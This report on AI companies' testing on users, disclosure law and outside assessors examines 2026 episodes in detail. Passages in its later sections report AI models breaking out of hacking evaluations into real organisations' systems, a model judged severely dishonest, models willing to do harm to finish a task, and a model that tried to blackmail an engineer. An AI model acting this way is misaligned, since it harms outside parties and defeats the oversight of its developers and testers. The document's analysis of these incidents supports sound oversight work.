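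The chance of exposure rises quickly with the number of people who know. Suppose each of ten employees has a 2% chance of talking to a journalist in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 - 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With 30 employees it is 45%, which rises to 70% over two years. A company with a threshold of 40% could therefore risk keeping a secret among ten employees but not among 30. Customers can also find things out for themselves, as ChatGPT's users did when OpenAI began routing their messages.

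Real figures for *p* are hard to find. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator, and report that the companies themselves had disclosed fewer than 2% of them. The incidents come from public databases, which can't include faults that stayed secret, so the study can't show what share of all faults outsiders uncover. If outsiders revealed 98 faults and companies revealed two, there could still be ten or ten thousand that nobody has heard of. The study also concentrates on filings for investors, and companies may have admitted some of the incidents elsewhere.

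The rule also ignores any credit for honesty. If candour wins back 4 of the 10 points lost over the fault, the threshold in the first example falls from 40% to 24%. Backlash raises the threshold, and the argument that it discourages publication amounts to saying that angry critics raise *d*. Timing also matters, because an executive who expects to leave within a year may care little about an exposure in three years' time, even though it would still harm the company. And since one company's failure lowers trust in others, some of the harm from a disclosure falls on competitors, which the disclosing company may welcome.

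A more serious flaw is that a company can satisfy the rule by making exposure less likely. It could tell fewer employees about the fault, or have them sign stricter confidentiality agreements, until *p* fell below the threshold. Silence would then be the right choice under the rule, even though the fault would be just as dangerous and fewer people could object.

The rule ignores the duty to be honest. If a business's AI agent might email the police about it, the business needs to know, even if nobody would ever find out that the developer knew. The rule also ignores the accidents that disclosure might prevent. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Finally, the rule treats all trust as worth keeping, even trust that customers would withdraw if they knew about a fault the developer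 had hidden. The people who used DISARM stopped trusting a chatbot that was misleading them, and they were better off for it.

### Wanting the results without trusting the company

In a June 2026 poll of 1,690 American adults, 89% supported requiring AI companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The same share wanted independent review of such systems before release.

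Far fewer people trust the companies' own judgement. When the pollsters asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, 14% chose its developer, Anthropic, and 30% chose the US government. The other 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation, so Anthropic's low figure reflects unfamiliarity as well as distrust. About a third of those who chose between the two picked Anthropic.

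A much larger survey, commissioned by Anthropic (2026), asked 51,993 Americans which institutions they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Only 15% trusted AI companies, the lowest figure for any institution on the list, while 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. The result is more believable because it is unflattering to the company that paid for it. But the survey asked about trust to make decisions, and someone could think AI companies should not make these decisions and still believe what they write in a system card.

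Neither survey can show how the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 affected public trust. Anthropic's survey ran in November and December 2025, six months before the launch. Verasight's ran about a week after Anthropic reversed course, but without an earlier poll for comparison, it can't show whether trust changed.

People demand information from companies they don't trust, and their distrust is a good reason to demand it. Someone confident that a developer would never release a dangerous model would have little need to see its test results. In their 2023 survey, Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. They asked about slowdowns and bans, which are heavier burdens than having to publish test results, but the same reasoning probably applies to disclosure.

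A restaurant's hygiene rating works in much the same way. A customer wants the rating on the door so that she can avoid a dirty kitchen, and if the rating is bad, she eats somewhere else. If the law forces every restaurant to post its rating, she also has less reason to admire the owner's honesty in posting it.

A legal duty to publish safety problems would take away some of the credit that a company like Anthropic can now earn by volunteering bad news. Disclosure would probably still reduce trust in the company, since Schilke and Reimann found that it did so whether it was voluntary or mandatory. But competitors would have to publish their problems too, and would bear the same loss of trust.

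Many Americans also want someone other than the companies to oversee the process. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute is an advocacy group, so its choice of questions calls for some caution, but Verasight's poll also found distrust of the companies. In that poll, 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. People who distrust the companies' motives may well see a candid safety report as advertising, as critics did with OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in.

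Some people say they would trust AI more if it were tested more carefully. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that in an online survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that companies could evaluate each release more carefully, and 55% said this would increase their trust in AI models. Among daily AI users, the figures were 78% and 72%.

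These are people's predictions of how they would feel, from a non-random sample. More careful evaluation would also uncover more faults. Someone who expects to trust AI more after longer testing may be imagining that the tests find nothing wrong, and could feel differently after reading that the model had tried to blackmail an engineer.

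## What do law and terms of service allow a company to test on its users?

Outside Europe, the terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give the companies broad freedom to test on users, and no general US law requires a private company to get its users' consent before a product test. The bigger legal risks are misleading customers and breaking European rules on health data and changes to a service.

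### What customers have agreed to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual customers outside Europe, don't mention experiments. They let the company change its services for "security or safety reasons" or "in the usual course of developing" them. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice only for changes to the terms themselves that seriously hurt the customer, so it can change the chatbot without warning. The routing test of September 2025 took place under an earlier version, but the current terms would cover it.

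Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to "modify, suspend, or discontinue the Services" at any time "without notice to you". These terms cover people who use Claude's own apps. Developers who connect their software to Claude have a separate commercial contract, so the consumer terms don't determine what Anthropic owed many of the organisations affected by the hidden safeguard in Fable 5.

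Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) makes a firmer promise to American users. Google will give "reasonable advance notice" of material changes that make a service worse for them, except in urgent situations such as preventing abuse. A safeguard against misuse might fit that exception, but a two-month comparison would be hard to describe as urgent.

European users have stronger contractual protections. The version of Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) for Denmark allows changes only "for valid reasons" and lets customers leave if a change does them more than minor harm. Google also mentions a "rigorous product research program" but doesn't say whether customers take part in it. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* require 30 days' notice of any change that seriously hurts the customer, which arguably includes changes to the chatbot.

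Under a 2019 EU directive on digital services, a company may alter a continuing service beyond what maintenance requires only if the contract gives a valid reason and the company clearly informs the customer. Companies that tell customers about such changes are therefore probably following the law rather than being generous. A secret change carries much more legal risk in the EU than in the United States.

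To learn from a change, the company must also study how people respond, and its privacy policy usually allows this. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists "conduct research" as one of the purposes for using personal data. Google (2026) uses data from its Gemini apps to develop new services and measure performance. Anthropic widened its wording in July 2026. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's research may now cover topics such as "the societal impacts of AI", and the company may publish anonymised or aggregated findings. Its summary for customers, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, mentions studies that people choose to join but not this broader purpose.

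OpenAI and Anthropic have thus avoided one of Facebook's mistakes, since Facebook's policy did not mention research when the company altered users' feeds. But a customer who accepts these documents does not learn when a test is running, what it compares or how to stay out of it. Both companies' opt-outs cover model training, so someone who has opted out can still end up in an A/B test.

A customer who objects afterwards has little to gain from a claim. If she pays $20 a month, the American terms limit what she can recover to $240 from OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic, unless the law entitles her to more. Unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account, OpenAI also requires most customers to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator, which few people would do over a week of poor answers.

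### Agreeing without reading

All this assumes that customers know what they have accepted. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, tested a much clearer request for consent than a clause in a long contract. Their participants played the ultimatum game, deciding whether to accept offers of money that could be unfair. Some could choose whether their decisions would help train an AI, and could read about how the AI would use those decisions. Most agreed to the training, and most chose not to read the details.

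Participants who agreed without reading the details played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read them rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, people spent about as long on a detailed notice as on a brief one, and the two had similar effects on their behaviour. Participants chose whether to read the details, so the first result may partly reflect the kind of person who reads notices. It still suggests that a company could ask for consent without spoiling every test, because many people would agree without reading and behave as usual, though their consent would hardly be informed.

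Terms of service are harder to follow than a notice in an experiment. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), Davidson, Burnat and colleagues compared the terms of five AI providers and found many passages vague or contradictory. Even they had trouble working out which of Google's documents applied to Gemini. They also cite research showing that privacy policies have become longer and harder to read over more than 20 years.

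Customers who do read everything may not know whom to ask about it. In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) searched the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found that none of the four companies named the staff, managers or directors accountable for responsible AI.

### When an ethics board must approve

The main American rule on research with people is the Common Rule, which many federal departments and agencies have adopted. It covers research that one of them conducts, funds or otherwise makes subject to the rule. Unless the research is exempt, an ethics board must approve the plan, and the researchers must normally obtain informed consent.

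The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". An A/B test that only helps OpenAI choose between two versions of ChatGPT arguably falls outside this definition. OpenAI's study of emotional attachment among ChatGPT users fits the definition much better, because the company published it for other researchers. But the rule doesn't apply without federal money or another federal link, so a private company can otherwise run either study without review by an ethics board.

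Universities often apply similar standards to all their research, regardless of who funds it. A company that works with a university usually faces a review it could have avoided by working alone. Outside researchers make a study more trustworthy but slower to approve, which gives a cautious company a reason not to involve them.

Even a review board can allow a test without consent if the test involves no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of everyday life, and would be impracticable if researchers had to ask for consent. The lack of consent must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and researchers should explain the study afterwards where appropriate. A test of where to put a button would easily meet these conditions, but a test on people who may be suicidal would probably fail them.

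Other rules cover some privately funded research. If a company tests a chatbot as a medical device, for example to treat depression, federal drug and device rules can require review by an ethics board and consent from participants. Maryland applies the federal standards to research on people, regardless of who funds it. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann argued in 2014 that Facebook and OkCupid had broken the Maryland law, but no court seems to have ruled on his argument.

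### Hidden changes and consumer law

Consumer law is a more serious obstacle to secret tests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices, and most states have similar laws. A practice is deceptive if a claim or an omission is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

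Secrecy makes both charges easier to bring. Customers can't avoid a change they don't know about, and small losses can add up to substantial harm if enough people suffer them. A clause that lets the company change its service doesn't excuse a misleading claim about that service, and a customer's agreement to arbitrate disputes doesn't stop a regulator from suing.

Two older cases resemble a hidden safeguard. AT&T sold mobile plans with "unlimited" data, then slowed heavy users' connections. The FTC sued in 2014, calling the slowdown unfair and the inadequate disclosure deceptive, and AT&T settled in 2019 for $60 million. Apple had a more protective motive. It slowed iPhones with worn batteries to keep them from shutting down unexpectedly. But it didn't clearly tell owners, and in 2020 it agreed to pay $113 million to settle an investigation by more than 30 states.

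Anthropic could defend its hidden safeguard in Fable 5 by noting that the system card described it from the start. However, a regulator would ask what a reasonable customer understood, and few customers read system cards. Anthropic could also argue that anyone who used Claude to build a competing model was breaking the contract. That defence wouldn't cover customers the safeguard flagged by mistake, or researchers whose work did not compete with Claude.

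OpenAI's routing test, in which some users saw GPT-4o in the menu while GPT-5 answered, raises a simpler problem. A product's name is a plain claim about what users are getting, although OpenAI could reply that it had announced the routing in advance.

It would be worse if a chatbot gave the wrong name when a user asked which model was answering. Aaronson and Moreno mention a Canadian case in which Air Canada was held liable for false information from its chatbot. A company that relies on its chatbot to disclose a switch of models should therefore make sure the answer is true.

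The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to win refunds. State attorneys general often have stronger powers, but they and the FTC can act only if they find out about the test.

### The DETOUR Act

Members of Congress have tried to regulate these experiments directly. In 2019, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, introduced the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act, which also covered manipulative page design. The bill applied to online services with more than 100 million monthly users, a threshold ChatGPT has far exceeded.

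Under the bill, a company could not divide its users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each user's informed consent. Agreeing to a general contract would not count as consent. The company would also have to tell users regularly about research meant to increase their engagement, and set up an "independent review board" with the power to change or reject experiments. The company would choose the board itself, which raises the same doubt about independence as Facebook's internal panel did.

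The bill would probably have covered OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering version of GPT-4o. It would have done little about the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, which had no comparison group and was not a study of users' behaviour. A company could also have avoided the consent rule by releasing an untested change to all users at once.

Consent would also make some tests less informative. Treiman and colleagues warn that people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. If the most distressed users refused, for example, a test could make a safeguard look better than it is. A board could weigh that problem against users' right to choose, but the bill required individual consent as well as a board.

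Warner and Fischer introduced versions of the bill again in 2021 and 2023. Congress passed none of the three.

### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already requires consent for some tests of AI systems on real people. Article 60 lets developers test certain high-risk systems this way before putting them on the market, including software for choosing job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. To test a new hiring system on real applicants, a company would need a testing plan and approval from a national authority, although 30 days without a reply can count as approval. The test could last up to six months and be extended once for up to another six, and staff would have to be able to reverse or ignore the system's decisions.

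Under Article 61, the company must tell the applicants, before they agree, the purpose of the test, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can refuse, or withdraw later without penalty and without giving a reason. The company must keep a dated record of their consent and give them a copy. The main exception is for law enforcement, when asking for consent would make the test impossible.

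These rules are far stricter than the American terms, but they apply to few chatbot experiments. A general chatbot doesn't go on the high-risk list just because people use it for sensitive conversations. Article 60 also covers testing before release, whereas most A/B tests change a product already released.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would delay the main duties for listed high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. It would also extend real-world testing to AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in May 2026. The Commission's proposal left the consent rule in place and would not have extended it to ordinary chatbot tests.

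### California and New York

The two best-known American state laws on advanced AI don't require companies to get users' consent to testing or to tell them about A/B tests. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Both laws focus on catastrophes, such as an AI helping someone build a weapon that kills dozens of people.

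SB 53 forbids developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. This rule could apply if a company lied about a safeguard against biological weapons, but it wouldn't help a customer whose chatbot became less friendly without notice.

### A secret test on distressed users

Suppose a company's software flags 200,000 adult users a week who seem to be in distress. The company secretly gives 1% of them, or 2,000 people, a more cautious model that suggests a helpline sooner and refuses to play a romantic partner. The rest keep the usual model. After eight weeks, staff plan to compare how often people in the two groups write about harming themselves.

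In the United States, a contract like OpenAI's or Anthropic's would allow the change. The Common Rule would not apply unless the test had a federal link, though a university partner would probably insist on a review. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would stop it. Another California law, SB 243, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing suicidal content, including referrals to crisis services. If the law covered this chatbot, the company could compare two procedures, but both groups would need one that met this requirement.

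The company's liability under consumer law would depend mostly on what it had told its customers. If the app was free and never named its models, a regulator would struggle to show that anyone had been misled or had lost much. A subscriber would have a much stronger complaint if she had chosen a particular model and the screen still showed its name. Good intentions would help the company against a charge of unfairness, which takes benefits into account, but not against a charge of deception. The company could remove most of this risk by naming the model beside each answer, and it would not have to reveal that a test was under way.

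The European version would need much more work. A record that someone seems suicidal is probably health data, which a company can use only with explicit consent or on another narrow legal ground. A general clause about research is unlikely to be enough. The company might also have to tell customers that it had altered the service. The AI Act's consent rule probably wouldn't apply if the software judged distress from typed words. New software that inferred emotions from people's voices could count as high-risk, and the company would then need an approved plan and each participant's consent to test it.

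The test's results could also create a legal problem. Suppose that after four weeks, people with the cautious model write about self-harm 20% less often. An ethics board could stop the test and move everyone to the better model, but this company has no board. If the company continues the test for another month and someone in the larger group dies, the family's lawyers may ask what it knew. Aaronson and Moreno report that the parents of a sixteen-year-old have already sued OpenAI after his suicide, and that seven other plaintiffs followed with suits over its chatbot's behavior in sensitive conversations.

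A risk-averse lawyer might therefore advise the company to give everyone the cautious model without testing it. The company would then have no document showing that it had kept a better model from 99% of its distressed users. But nobody would know whether the cautious model was better, and any harm it did would reach all 200,000.

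## What do AI companies now promise, and did public criticism bring it about?

The law leaves companies largely free to test on their customers, so their voluntary promises matter. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised a good deal about letting outsiders inspect their models, but little about telling customers when they are part of a test.

### Telling users about safeguards

Anthropic's clearest commitment to users came out of the June 2026 reversal. It amended the Fable 5 system card, deleting the word "further" from one passage to clarify that its safeguard on frontier AI development was "no longer different in nature" from the model's other safeguards. Users can therefore see when the safeguard takes effect. The change does not cover skills that Anthropic limits during training, as it did with Fable 5.2.

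OpenAI also gives the most notice where the danger is hacking. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, announced stronger safeguards because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. It had a section on what this would mean for users, so a security researcher could prepare for blocked requests. For emotional conversations, OpenAI still promises only that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. Google's main commitment to users remains the advance notice in its American terms of service.

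### Customers as test subjects

AI companies have promised less about consent. OpenAI came closest to promising it in 2025, when it offered to let users opt in to some early tests after an update made GPT-4o flattering. It did not promise to stop testing on people who hadn't opted in.

Anthropic has meanwhile let outsiders study its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed studies and the company ran them with its privacy-preserving analysis tool. The groups at Stanford and Oxford each used about 250,000 ordinary Claude conversations, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, used about 250,000 coding conversations. The groups first tested their settings on a public dataset, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams checked the final versions.

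The pilot had a good purpose, since data on how people use AI is concentrated in a few companies and the public datasets lean towards casual use. But Anthropic left out all data from its Team, Enterprise and API customers, which are mostly businesses. The conversations therefore came from individual users, who have the least power to negotiate.

Barnes (2026) made the broader charge in *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, published in the New Republic on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The article starts with the 400-page prospectus the company filed on 26 October. Barnes accepts that Anthropic has tried to ensure its products are safe, but writes that "troubling questions remain".

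The headline is accurate in at least one respect, because the unfinished classifiers in Fable 5 caused problems for customers whose requests were harmless. But the words "test subjects" also suggest a designed study, and companies learn most of what they do from customers by watching for problems after a release. Monitoring of that kind is a weaker charge, and companies have a decent answer to it.

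Some faults are too rare to find without real users. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every million conversations. A company that tests it on 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. For a 95% chance, it would need about three million conversations, all realistic enough that the model didn't detect the test. If customers have 50 million conversations a day, the fault will appear about 50 times on the first day. Other harms take time to develop. A one-hour study with volunteers can't show whether people become dependent on a chatbot over six months.

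Medicine has the same problem, since some side effects appear only after millions of people take a drug. But drug companies must first run trials on consenting volunteers, and patients get a leaflet listing the known risks. Rare faults justify monitoring a new model closely after release, but not concealing that the model is new or that the company is still adjusting its safeguards. A user who knows this can decide not to ask the model about a dose of medicine.

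### Tests that reached people outside

Testing models in the laboratory instead of on customers does not always protect the public. In the summer of 2026, several tests of hacking skills affected organisations that had no part in them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

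Anthropic began the review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified the three incidents by Friday. It notified the organisations on Monday and published its report on Thursday 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic moved quickly once it looked, but the earliest incident dated from April. For about three months nobody knew about it, including the people whose systems a Claude model had entered. They depended entirely on the company to search its records and tell them. In one incident, software that a model had released also ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic told the security company that owned one of them and the service that had distributed the software, but did not report telling the owners of the other 14.

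The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar failure the same week. It reports that in 122 runs of its hacking challenges on several models, it found 19 cases, across 10 runs, where a model had gone beyond the limits of the test. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Most came from one sustained line of activity by a single copy of Mythos 5, so the count is a poor guide to how often the model would do this. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. According to its technical report, quoted by Willison, the models' attempts were unsuccessful and there was no known real-world harm.

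Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026) reports that the institute began investigating within an hour of noticing the activity on 28 July. The institute ended the tests and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on such attacks, the same day.

| Test | Discovery | Who heard first | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the break-in itself by 16 July | Hugging Face, from OpenAI, after 16 July | 21 July |
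| Anthropic's three incidents | 23–24 July | The affected organisations, 27 July | 30 July |
| UK institute's test | 28 July | National Cyber Security Centre, 28 July | 4 August |

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that two outside testing partners, one of them presumably the institute, had found incidents involving its models. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators again suspected a stunt to show off powerful products. That is less plausible here, because the institute has no model to sell and the incident embarrassed it.

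In July, Anthropic considered its cyber incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed two alignment problems. The models had interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. A report on 9 September added a fourth incident. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* finds that this report contradicts the July explanation, though Anthropic had begun to change its account nine days earlier.

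A company that publishes within a week will get some things wrong, and an early report with later corrections is better than months of silence. Still, the first version reflected better on Claude than the corrected one, which is a reason to want someone else to investigate. In the September report, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate for an initial eight weeks. METR would get transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it.

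Anthropic published its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 9 October, more than ten weeks after the institute detected the incident. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", much harsher language than it had used in July.

Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow new rules. By default, the test environment should have no internet access. Each prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed, and a monitor should stop any run that goes beyond them and alert a human. These rules would probably have prevented the July incidents. But neither the July report nor the August list of changes sets a deadline for telling outsiders about future incidents. The people affected also have no contract with the company to enforce or subscription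 to cancel.

### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started.

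EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have desks, company equipment and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in certain predefined categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, showed how much this power can matter. The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal and describe what was missing, so readers know how much was removed but have to rely on METR's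 description of it.

The work was also fairly small. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit, and adds that METR has too few people and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it.

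METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic, which partly answers the first point. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. But the objection about authority still holds. Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't send its examiners away.

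OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. The company then published principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, these include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

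Their assignments are narrower than Altman suggested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models work against their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviors such as deception and manipulation. METR will examine one very large training run. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

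Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to staff. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators until it fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". Korbak has a grievance, but he also knows the arrangements from the inside. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this work and that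 it expects to deepen the relationships.

Google's published example is more modest. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on a form of outside testing in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This stops the company from preparing its model for those prompts, but outsiders learn nothing from it about how the company treats its users.

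The assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic might not do so either. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. METR's task at Anthropic is to check commitments, which could include the promise that no classifier secretly weakens an answer. METR also has the kind of access that could help settle the sabotage accusations of November. Neither METR nor Anthropic appears to have published such a check.

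### What criticism changed

The June reversal is the strongest evidence that public criticism can change what AI companies promise. Anthropic reversed its decision within about two days, and no new law or rival's promise appeared in that time. Investors probably don't explain the reversal, because the company had already filed for its stock market listing when it launched the hidden safeguard.

The critics had unusual leverage because many were customers who could move their work to another model, and some were also experts whose opinions other customers follow. The concession they won was fairly easy for Anthropic to make, since it kept the restriction and had expected it to affect very little traffic.

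ChatGPT users who objected to routing in 2025 could also leave, and there were probably far more of them, but OpenAI didn't let them turn it off. An opt-out would have weakened a protection for people at risk of suicide while OpenAI faced lawsuits over such deaths. These two cases suggest that companies concede more readily when doing so has few drawbacks for them than when many customers are angry, though two cases can't establish a rule.

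Criticism explains Anthropic's incident reports less well. The company says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its review, which began two days later. On 28 July METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. This came too late to prompt the review, but it may have influenced the agreement for METR to investigate. Anthropic may also have feared exposure, since Hugging Face had discovered the break-in to its own systems and one of the three organisations might do the same. Anthropic had little choice but to report the British case, because a government body had found the problem and was going to publish it.

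The promise of outside assessors is the hardest to attribute clearly to public criticism or to other causes. NPR links Altman's promise to the attack on Hugging Face, which drew public attention to catastrophic risks, and to Anthropic's plan for a similar programme. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges growing discussion of slowing AI development after the incidents, and mentions a letter calling for coordination that many of its employees had signed. Anthropic has reason to listen to those employees because its researchers are its main asset and they can leave.

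The companies had been moving in this direction before the public alarm. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, and its staff began the November study on 12 August, a month before Amodei's promise. OpenAI had described the confidentiality and publication terms for its outside testers in an earlier post. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) came out on 29 May, before any of the summer's incidents became public. The alarm probably made the promises larger and brought them sooner, but it did not create the idea.

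Competition and the prospect of regulation also played a part. Altman matched Anthropic's offer within days, and MINT Research describes deep access for auditors as becoming a legal obligation under an Illinois law, SB 315. Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, which would let it help shape rules it may later have to follow.

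The wider public influences AI companies mainly by frightening politicians, who can then frighten investors. Most people have no subscription to cancel in protest. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) in June that anyone betting on these companies should have expected the government to intervene.

Anthropic's listing explains some of its candour but little else. The State of AI notes that the company had to state what it believed the risks were in a prospectus that its officers and directors had to sign. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which is a stronger reason to be frank than a week of criticism on social media. But a prospectus is written for investors, and a warning deep inside it does little for someone using Claude. The listing also can't explain why OpenAI made a similar promise about assessors.

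Companies sometimes change course without outside pressure. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its model training environments for about a month because new ones were arriving faster than it could check them. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Anthropic didn't describe the freeze publicly until the end of August, but the freeze began before the summer's incidents, so outside criticism of them can't have caused it.

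Competition can also lead a company to drop a promise that experts value. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development if its safety measures fell behind. According to Memorandum, the new policy set two conditions for any pause, which independent evaluators noted would be much harder to meet. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that the old commitment was untenable while less careful competitors continued development.

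The promises about assessors could lapse too once attention moves elsewhere. Transluce has only six weeks at OpenAI, and Apollo's four months will end in the spring of 2027. If OpenAI then grants the access Altman described, without a new scandal, pressure from critics will look less important than it does now, but if it lets the pilots lapse, Korbak will have been right.
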